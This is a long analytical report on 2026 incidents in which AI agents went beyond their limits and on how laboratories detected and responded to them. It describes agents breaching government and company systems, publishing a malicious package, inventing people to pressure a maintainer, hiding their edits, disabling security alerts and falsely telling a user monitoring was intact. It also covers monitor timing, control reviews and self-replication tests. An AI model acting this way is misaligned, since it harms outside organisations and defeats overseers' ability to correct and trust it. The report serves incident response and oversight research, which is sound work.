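The OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents that the government later tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

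The direct harm seems small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* lists credentials among the items the agent consulted, but this conflicts with OpenAI's notice and remains unconfirmed.

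According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), OpenAI detected the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, after 84 days, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, after 98 days. The last two figures count from the US date of the breach to Australian dates. With Australian dates throughout, they are 83 and 97 days. The one-day difference matters little here, but mixing time zones could reverse the order of two events that happened an hour apart.

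By August the agent had already read the files, but someone else could still have used the same flaw to break in. The flaw stayed open until Services Australia took the portal offline at 6 p.m. on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the available evidence showed no broader compromise, but OpenAI couldn't have counted on that in August.

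The notice also travelled slowly. OpenAI sent it at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday to an email address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first read it during a daily check the next afternoon, 35 and a half hours later, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, after the weekend. The portal went offline five days and 15 hours after the email arrived. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September. Services Australia could have taken the portal offline sooner, because it mainly gave researchers aggregated statistics and a few days without it would have done little harm.

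OpenAI's delay of about 30 days looks less exceptional beside the agency's own record. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven financial years. The agency reported 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the breach. But OpenAI was also the intruder, and it knew of an open flaw that the owner did not know about.

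### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He called the company's response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear.

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. The first was that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying it had learned from a novel situation that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The second, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports, was that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical staff to contact.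 The second reason explains the choice of inbox. The first is less convincing, because by August OpenAI had already notified one victim with partial information. It had contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on 20 July, while it was still investigating.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Since then, he said, the company has notified affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and it told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

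The number of sites known to be affected grew after the first disclosure. On 24 September, the government knew of three other websites that the agents might have used, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said those visits appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public. Early statements about an incident's extent should therefore include a date and a warning that the search is continuing.

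### Anthropic's three breaches

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet on Thursday 23 July. They found suspicious runs that day, and Anthropic immediately stopped all its cybersecurity tests, before it knew how serious the runs were. By Friday it had identified six runs in which models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days.

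All three breaches happened during exercises involving Irregular, an outside testing company. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left access open.

In the most serious breach, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. In another breach, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped by itself after concluding that the target was real.

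Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the breaches. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the breaches. Three days is much better than the month OpenAI took, but Anthropic had also failed to check the test environment's internet connections or watch the runs as they happened. It acknowledges that both measures would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

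### Why a published package keeps acting

In the third breach, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of ready-made components that programmers add to their Python programs. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point, and the agent used them to get further into the company's systems.

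After a package is published, the registry supplies copies to any computer that requests one, with no further action from the author. Many computers do this automatically, for instance when a company rebuilds a program from its components. The code then runs with whatever permissions it has on the computer that installed it. If Anthropic had shut down the agent a minute after publication, PyPI would still have distributed the package and the scanner would still have sent out its credentials, but the agent could not have used them.

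Removing a package stops new downloads from the registry, but it does not clean computers where the package is already installed. Other servers may also keep copies to speed up downloads. In this case, PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, long before Anthropic knew it existed. Otherwise, it might have remained available for weeks.

The attack on each of the 15 systems could not be undone once the package ran there, so the best time to intervene was before publication. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, and that this would be "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that everything around it was simulated. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, and the model spent some time trying to get a phone number and money to pay for one. Anthropic does not say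 how long this took, but a monitor reading the reasoning or watching for new outside accounts would have had several chances to stop the run.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times in total to compare two simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, which took place between 25 and 28 July.

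Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, partly because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means.

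In the most serious run, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and examined it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer later refused it.

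The maintainer's refusal mattered more than anything AISI did, because if the maintainer had accepted and released the code, users could have installed it before AISI's alarm went off. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. A plan should not rely on an outsider who does not know a test is taking place.

AISI learned of the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the proposal on GitHub. They declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

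An hour is a good response time, but detection had taken up to three days. Even an instant shutdown after the alert would have come only an hour sooner. The alert was also partly luck, because the agent triggered it by using the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that used an ordinary connection might not have set it off. AISI now plans to monitor tests as they run.

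### What the incident audit measures

In an audit, Bouke looked for incidents from January 2025 to 26 September 2026 in which an agent acted, or tried to act, outside the limits its operator had set. Bouke required a primary source for each, such as a developer's own report, and found 22. Twelve happened during model evaluations, six during a developer's internal testing, and only one in ordinary use. In the other three, agents in training or under evaluation reached public online services.

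The audit gives the months of both the event and its disclosure for 19 incidents, but it does not report an average delay. The median delay calculated from these dates is three months, and the range is zero to eleven. In the case with the longest delay, an agent uploaded files in October 2025 so that it could cite them, and its developer disclosed this in September 2026.

The true delays are probably longer, because the audit can only include incidents that someone has disclosed. The months are also a rough measure, since an event on 31 July that its developer discloses on 1 August counts as one month. The sample includes two deliberate experiments whose effects never left the sandbox, and it dates the Hugging Face case from May, when agents first misbehaved, although the break-in came in July. A second person checked some of Bouke's other answers without seeing them first, but did not check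 the dates.

Most of the reports on evaluations also lack a detection date. Anyone trying to shorten the delay needs that date, because better monitoring would shorten only the time before detection. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to detect the breach and about 30 more to tell the government, which took another 14 to tell the public.

Bouke also offers a model of how the risk grows during a run. At each attempt, the run may end because the agent completes its task (with probability *s*), stops safely (*g*) or has an effect outside its limits (*e*), or because a monitor shuts it down (*d*). If these probabilities stay constant, the chance of an effect outside the limits within *K* attempts is

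*F(K) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K], where h = s + g + e + d*

For example, suppose that *s* and *e* are each 1% and the agent never gives up. Over 100 attempts without a monitor, the chance is about 43%. A monitor that ends 8% of the remaining runs at each attempt reduces it to 10%. A monitor that only keeps records leaves *d* at zero and the chance at 43%. A laboratory that logs everything but reads the logs three months later is in roughly this position. The real probabilities are unknown because incident reports rarely include the number of attempts that a barrier blocked.

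### Searching the old logs

Once it is too late for a shutdown to help, responders start with the logs, and they first have to stop any automatic deletion. If OpenAI had kept records for only 30 days, its records of the Medicare breach would have been deleted more than three weeks before anyone looked for them.

A narrow question is usually the best place to start. Anthropic asked which of its cybersecurity tests might have reached the internet, and it had identified three breaches by the second day. OpenAI is searching much more widely, through about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025. Information Age reports that the search uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. Network records can make such a search cheaper because they are much smaller than full transcripts. Responders can list every outside address the agents contacted, remove the approved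 ones, and read the runs that contacted the others first.

A narrow search will miss incidents. Bouke lists another Claude incident from January that Anthropic disclosed only in September, so the July search either missed it or did not cover it. In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and it tried seven more times. Responders should widen the search after the first results and look for runs in which an agent repeatedly tried to quit.

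The laboratory's own logs may also be incomplete, so the affected organisation has to check its own records. Services Australia reviewed its records to confirm that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Outsiders can sometimes make similar checks on public websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers used the German programming wiki's edit history to rebuild the agents' deleted messages. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed that incident only after Reuters reported it.

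### Finding, withdrawing and notifying

The search should produce a list of everyone the agents affected, which may be longer than the list of systems they broke into. It should include people who received an agent's messages, owners of computers that installed its software, websites where it opened accounts, and shared suppliers. Bouke's audit includes intrusions by Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark in tests by Irregular, which Anthropic also used. A laboratory that finds a fault in a supplier's test environment should tell the supplier immediately, so that the supplier can warn its other customers.

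Responders then have to remove whatever the agents published, usually with help from the site that hosts it. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Before removing an item, responders should save a copy and any record of who downloaded it. For a malicious package, that record may be the only way to find the computers that still need cleaning. Anthropic mentions notices to PyPI and the three breached organisations, but does not say whether the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package were warned.

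Responders should send a private notice as soon as they know whom to warn and what that organisation can do. The notice should give the time of the event with its time zone, the system involved, any flaw that remains open and what the sender does not yet know. It should also name a contact who can answer questions the same day. On 17 September, Australia's cyber intelligence agency arranged a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, and the earliest date they agreed on was five days later. Responders can send a copy of the notice to a general inbox, but someone should also telephone the organisation or its national cybersecurity agency. If responders cannot find the organisation, as happened at first with Anthropic's third victim, its hosting company may be able to pass on the message.

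An early warning that proves false wastes people's time, but the recipient can judge whether it is worth investigating. Sending the warning privately avoids publishing a description of an open flaw, which may help criminals. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Such an agreement is sensible while the owner repairs the system, but it should have an end date because other organisations may have the same flaw.

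## OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule and whether alarms come in time

In August 2026, OpenAI began giving its staff 30 minutes after a serious alarm about one of its models to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause whatever the model is doing. This rule would have required on-call staff to pause a test run that they let continue on 27 June even though they knew its agents were misusing a shared server.

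### What the rule requires

The alarms come from chain-of-thought monitoring. In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI sets a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, who may end the experiments involved. If the paged teams cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

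Only part of the process was running when OpenAI published the report.

| Part of the response | In operation by late August 2026 | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Covers training and tests of the most capable models, and internal coding | Coverage of all work in which a model can use tools |
| Alerts | Round-the-clock paging for the most severe | A scale of severity levels with a set response to each |
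| Stopping | Paged staff can end experiments and should pause them if doubt remains | Automatic termination of tests if nobody answers, and tools to halt every run of one type |
| Decisions | An existing AI safety incident plan | Clear rules on who may decide what |

The first 30 minutes begin when a monitor flags the activity, so the rule doesn't limit how long an agent may misbehave unnoticed. It also doesn't limit how long the pause takes to carry out. "Relevant activity" could mean a single run or every run that can reach the same server. The broader reading is safer, because in July agents in separate runs shared stolen keys.

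OpenAI promised to clarify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart, but the report does not name the roles. This matters because someone who can end one experiment overnight may have no authority to halt a training run or contact a victim. The rule does settle disagreements among the paged teams. If one team still thinks the alarm may be real after 30 minutes, nobody has shown conclusively that it is false, so the activity should stop.

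In September, OpenAI also announced that any employee may flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and ask the company to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The team that noticed agents on the internet in May could have used such a procedure. But a request to investigate does not stop a run, so the employee may have to wait for someone else to act.

### How far an hour goes

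If staff use both allowances in full, an hour passes between the monitor's flag and the decision to pause. The table compares that hour with the speed of earlier incidents, assuming a monitor flags the first event immediately.

| From | To | Time available | Result of a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the command to delete PocketOS's database | Database deleted | 9 seconds | Far too late |
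| Hugging Face's server discloses credentials | Agents post them for other agents to use | 26 minutes | 34 minutes too late |
| An agent prepares the file that will expose those credentials | The server discloses them | 1 hour 26 minutes | 26 minutes to spare |
| Alert on OpenAI's network on 19 July | Agents read 956 secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes to spare |
| Agents run code in one part of Hugging Face's systems | They control machines across several clusters | Under 13 hours | Up to 12 hours to spare |

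An hour would therefore have been enough to prevent most of the spread inside Hugging Face and to protect OpenAI's own secrets on 19 July. Some of these margins are small. If the monitor had taken 12 minutes to detect the file that exposed the credentials, staff would have had only 14 minutes left to carry out the stop.

The rule can't help with a deletion that takes nine seconds, because an hour is 400 times as long. Automatic termination wouldn't help either if it first waited for a person to answer, so actions this fast still need a safeguard such as delayed deletion.

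The half-hour notification goal should be the easiest part to shorten, since a program can send a message in seconds. Triage is harder to speed up because someone has to read what the agent did and work out whether its task allowed it.

### Whether OpenAI would have had a day's warning

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had in August would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first breached Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to arrive before 04:38 UTC on 10 July.

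OpenAI's own timeline makes this plausible. The agents had reached the internet more than three days before the breach. By 20:16 on 9 July, 32 hours before the breach, two of them had full interactive control of the Modal customer's program. Even if the monitor had missed the first signs, it could still have given a day's warning.

OpenAI supports the claim with only one sentence and does not say which event would have triggered the page, how many transcripts it checked, or how often the same monitor raises false alarms on ordinary runs. The improved monitor may also do worse on an intrusion unlike the one in July.

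OpenAI described its method more fully for an earlier monitoring system. It recreated a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, but with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, a model looking for a missing resource connected to other machines and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. The attempt may have been harmless in context, but the July intrusion also began with small steps, and the first outside page the agents reached was a public list of software bugs.

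Only the most severe alerts page staff around the clock. The monitor would very probably have flagged something by 9 July. It is less certain that the alert would have been severe enough to page anyone, or that staff would then have stopped all the affected runs.

### How early detectors flag a harmful step

Most safety tests for agents measure whether a detector flags a harmful run, even if only at the end. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measure when the alert arrives. They started with 127 patterns of harmful behaviour from security databases, records of AI incidents and their own work with agents. They then had language models write 9,429 step-by-step records of coding agents at work, averaging about 13 steps each.

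In each harmful record, the agent begins a legitimate task and at a known step starts doing harm, such as stealing data, deleting files or installing a hidden way back in. Each is paired with a harmless record in which the agent does the same task properly. Reviewers with security experience checked where the harm began, and their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. About 8% of the records in the main test set are harmful.

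The main score is the early intervention rate:

*early intervention rate = harmful runs first flagged between the first harmful step and three steps later / all harmful runs flagged*

If the first harmful step is step 8, an alert at any step from 8 to 11 counts as early. An alert at step 5 does not count because the agent has done nothing harmful yet, and an alert at step 12 is too late.

One detector, which used 847 text patterns to recognise dangerous commands, flagged 86% of the harmful runs. But its early intervention rate was only 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 that random timing would have scored. It therefore gave a well-timed alert in only about 20% of all the harmful runs (0.86 × 0.23). The best-timed detector, which assessed the meaning of the agent's actions, scored 0.89 for early intervention, about four times the pattern detector's rate. The usual measures of accuracy do not show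 this difference.

The detector's main fault was firing too soon. More than three-quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still working normally. This makes the score harder to apply to a pause rule, because an early alert could still prevent the harm if staff paused the agent and did not restart it. The score also counts only the first alert in a run, so if staff dismissed a premature alert and the detector fired again at the right moment, the second alert would be ignored.

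The score also counts time in steps. Felicia and colleagues chose three steps as roughly the time in which a person or an automatic control can halt an agent, but that is optimistic for a person, who takes minutes to respond. On the Saturday of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents averaged about 160 recorded actions every half hour.

The records are also short, artificial and cleaner than real logs, so the 0.89 probably overstates how well the better detector would do in a real laboratory. The rate also leaves out harmful runs that a detector missed completely. Felicia and colleagues found no method that combined high detection, few false alarms and good timing. They conclude that pattern detectors in general are unsuited to watching agents in real time. That seems too broad, because a simple pattern can still be useful if it blocks a known destructive command before it runs.

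### When to pause before the facts are certain

Since alarms are unreliable, responders need a way to decide while an alarm may still be false. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real, *H* the extra harm if they wait, and *C* the cost of a needless pause. On average, waiting costs *p × H* and pausing costs *(1 − p) × C*. They should therefore pause if

*p × H > (1 − p) × C*

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the incident is real, waiting would add $2 million of harm if it is, and a needless pause would cost $50,000. The expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000. The expected cost of pausing is 0.95 × $50,000 = $47,500, so responders should pause even though the alarm is probably false.

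Setting the two sides equal gives the lowest probability that justifies a pause:

*p = C / (H + C) = $50,000 / $2,050,000 ≈ 2.4%*

Nobody will know these figures precisely during an incident, but rough estimates are often enough. With a 5% chance that the incident is real, pausing is the better choice if waiting would add more than $950,000 of harm. The formula leaves out the cost of pausing during a real incident because the operator would have to stop the agent anyway.

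*H* is only the harm that waiting adds, so it depends on how long responders wait. If the $2 million builds up evenly over 13 hours, another half hour adds about $77,000, for an expected cost of less than $4,000 at a 5% probability. If a half-hour check has an even chance of clearing a false alarm, it would save almost $24,000 in needless pauses on average, so checking first makes sense. But if a point of no return may fall within that half hour, the whole $2 million is at stake and the pause should come first. A fixed 30-minute limit is therefore reasonable for gradual harm but too slow for sudden harm, and OpenAI could set a shorter limit for agents that can do something irreversible.

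The calculation also assumes that the pause works. If it would prevent only 40% of the extra harm, the expected benefit falls to $40,000, which is less than the $47,500 cost. An unreliable stop control therefore makes a pause harder to justify, which is a good reason to test the control regularly.

A laboratory may also underestimate *H* if it counts only its own losses. In July, OpenAI would have borne the losses from a longer halt to testing, while Hugging Face suffered the intrusion. The estimate should include harm to outsiders, or the laboratory will let too many suspicious runs continue.

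### The case for investigating first

If only 5% of alarms are real, staff will pause 19 harmless runs for each dangerous one they stop. With the same figures, the 19 needless pauses cost $950,000 and the useful one prevents $2 million of harm, so the policy still saves money. But people who have been woken 19 times for nothing may not take the next alarm seriously. They may also rate alerts as less severe to avoid the interruptions. The timing scores in *StepShield* show that a detector can raise many premature alarms, but they don't measure how people respond.

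Stopping a run can also destroy evidence. A snapshot can save the agent's working memory, but once the agent stops, investigators can no longer watch which accounts it uses or which other agents it contacts, and temporary web addresses may expire. Sometimes the stop causes damage, for instance by interrupting an agent halfway through changing a database.

These drawbacks are real, but staff can reduce most of them without leaving the agent active. They can freeze a run instead of ending it, then investigate. If stopping the run halfway would do damage, they can block its network access first. After each false alarm, someone should find out why the detector fired and fix the detector, so that people keep trusting the alerts. Investigating before pausing is best reserved for agents whose actions are all reversible, or for alarms that responders can check in a minute or two.

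### The alarm of 20 September 2026

A real incident tested the new process less than four weeks after OpenAI announced it. An agent in a training run was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, and it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to question a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task.

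DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. The agent received its first outside reply at 09:50. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34, when someone stopped it manually.

Detection worked well in this case. The alert reached a person within 15 minutes of the first outside reply, half the time OpenAI allows for notification alone. But the pause came about two hours late. It was due by 10:32, or by 10:35 if the 30 minutes began with the acknowledgement. The response was still faster than on 19 July, when more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs.

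TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. According to Business Standard, this caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped the run. Staff may have assumed that an alert serious enough to require a stop would already have triggered one. The rule was clear about whether to stop the run. The alarm was not false, because an agent without internet access had received a reply from the internet.

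A response plan should therefore cover what to do if the automatic stop fails. For example, the person who acknowledges the alert could check after two minutes that the run has ended, and stop it manually if it hasn't. That person also needs to know in advance that they don't need further permission to stop it.

The delay seems to have done little harm, since the agent only asked a chatbot questions and never identified the person. But a capable agent can do a lot in two and a half hours, as the events of 19 July showed.

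The monitoring was also less reliable than this one alert suggests. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way, and that the monitors had underrated the severity of some of them. The monitors sometimes treated an agent's failure to get useful information as evidence that it had not got out. A monitor should rate severity by what the agent reached, because the next request may succeed. DonanımHaber adds that a separate sensor for unusual network traffic did not cover this training environment. OpenAI recorded the requests, but only the chain-of-thought monitor was checking for them.

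### The eleven-day pause

After stopping the run, OpenAI decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The company's reason, quoted in Business Standard, was that its safety case (the argument that the work was safe enough to continue) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. It also decided not to resume training that model, although the training already penalised such behaviour.

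This response was much broader than the 30-minute rule requires. It was sensible because other runs might have had the same gap, and OpenAI knew by then that the problem was real. The longer pause also avoided a repeat of early July, when OpenAI had restarted its tests after two days.

OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. If OpenAI had resumed as soon as it closed the original gap, those routes would still have been open.

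OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the move to offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI also reported improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems, which matter more for the 30-minute rule because the shutdown had failed. The most useful evidence would be a drill in which someone triggers a real alert without warning and measures how long the run takes to stop.

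OpenAI's assurance about the remaining risks is limited. According to The Tribune, the company found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out routes that take more effort. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

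### Reviewing work before it takes effect

A rule triggered by an alarm does not work if the agent turns the alarm off. On 3 October, two days after training resumed, an OpenAI agent disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The agent's stated reason was that a staff member had asked it to create some test tasks and told it not to send messages about them. Three days later, another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving and then told the user it had not.

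Both agents were doing ordinary internal coding work, and nobody outside the company seems to have been harmed. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A second system, outside the agent's reach, would be a partial remedy if it raised an alarm whenever a monitor went silent. Checking the agent's changes before they take effect is safer still.

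In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) develop this approach for a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. The danger they consider is scheming, in which the agent secretly works against its owner's intentions. They assume that the agent writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many small changes.

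The agent can propose changes, but each must pass several checks before it becomes part of the product's code. Every change must correspond to an approved requirement. Different automated tools test it on systems that the agent cannot alter, and another tool looks at all the agent's changes together, in case changes that look harmless separately combine into something dangerous. Two people then review anything relevant to safety, at first without seeing the agent's explanation, so that it cannot influence their judgement.

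A slow alarm matters less when reviewers check changes before they take effect, because the company can take a day to examine a harmful one. The checks would also have been useful against the agent that removed OpenAI's monitoring, because reviewers would have compared the code itself with what the user had asked for.

Some problems will come to light only after a change has passed, so Barrett and colleagues add a quarantine. When the company confirms that the agent has been scheming, it suspends that copy of the agent and identifies everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean. It removes all of this from every version of the product in development and holds it until someone has checked it again. This is safer than removing only the change that raised the alarm, because the agent may have prepared others.

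The quarantine depends on a complete record of who wrote what, so the agent must not be able to edit that record. Waiting for confirmation also means accepting more of the agent's changes in the meantime. It would be better to stop accepting them as soon as there is an unresolved alarm, and to remove the older work once there is stronger evidence. Holding changes back for a few hours does little harm.

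None of this has been tried in a real company. The plan lists tests that would support it, including a drill with a real alarm to measure how long suspension takes and whether the quarantine catches everything. Another test would check whether reviewers miss more faults as they work through more changes, which would provide some of the missing evidence on tired reviewers. The plan marks the results of all these tests "to be gathered".

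Review is harder when an agent has to act immediately, for example when it browses the web or answers customers. OpenAI offers a faster form of review for its coding agent, in which a second model examines any action that needs extra permissions before it runs. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined from the Hugging Face incident. This is encouraging, but a single missed action can still cause lasting harm if it is irreversible.

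Quarantining the agent also doesn't make any robots already sold with its code safer. The fictional company would have to audit every version it had shipped with the agent's work and recall the robots if the audit failed. Until then, it would rely on physical limits built into the robots, such as a maximum force that no software can override.

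## Plans for AI systems that copy themselves

Plans for stopping AI systems that copy themselves from computer to computer exist only as proposals and exercises. There is no public record of a model spreading this way outside a test, so nobody has tried the plans on a real case. To replicate, a model has to get into another computer, copy its weights and supporting software there, and start the copy running. If the copies do the same, there may soon be more than anyone can find, on machines with many different owners.

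### Whether models can replicate outside a laboratory

In December 2025, AISI reported that models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It also had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously. AISI's published test, RepliBench, scores the necessary skills separately, so a model can do well on it without being able to carry out the whole sequence.

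Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence, from hacking to self-replication, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one trial it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

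The researchers had made this much easier than it would be elsewhere. Each target had one simple flaw, no defences and the powerful chips the copy needed, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think that finding and getting into such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to real spread. This is close to the weakness AISI had seen.

An AI system that copies itself may still spread even if its attacks have a low success rate. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test in an isolated network where individual attacks were unreliable, but the remaining copies kept trying difficult targets until one got in.

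The most recent warning concerns household devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which a small model managed to run on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of this size could do many of the steps of self-replication separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the larger model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, completed the whole sequence in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

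Outside experts mostly accept that AI is moving toward self-replication but dispute how urgent the problem is. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, quoted in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, expects self-replicating models to appear but points out that Anthropic used an emulated network that was trivial to break into. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates models, would have predicted summer 2027. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

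A review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative", based on two 2025 studies with conflicting findings. That rating is still fair for sustained spread against real defences, which nobody has shown, but it seems too low for the copying itself, which Air and colleagues have demonstrated from start to finish.

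The evidence that a model would do this on its own is much weaker. A person could also release one deliberately, even if the model had no motive of its own. Both possibilities are serious enough to plan for, although Air and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer holds up a release because of a model's ability to copy itself, and that Anthropic has dropped this ability from the thresholds for its stronger safeguards.

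### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, sets out a framework for responding once an AI system is outside human control. The first step is to determine whether people can still regain control. If they can't, a response plan is useless and only earlier preparation could have helped. If they can, but at extreme cost, the right plan depends on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

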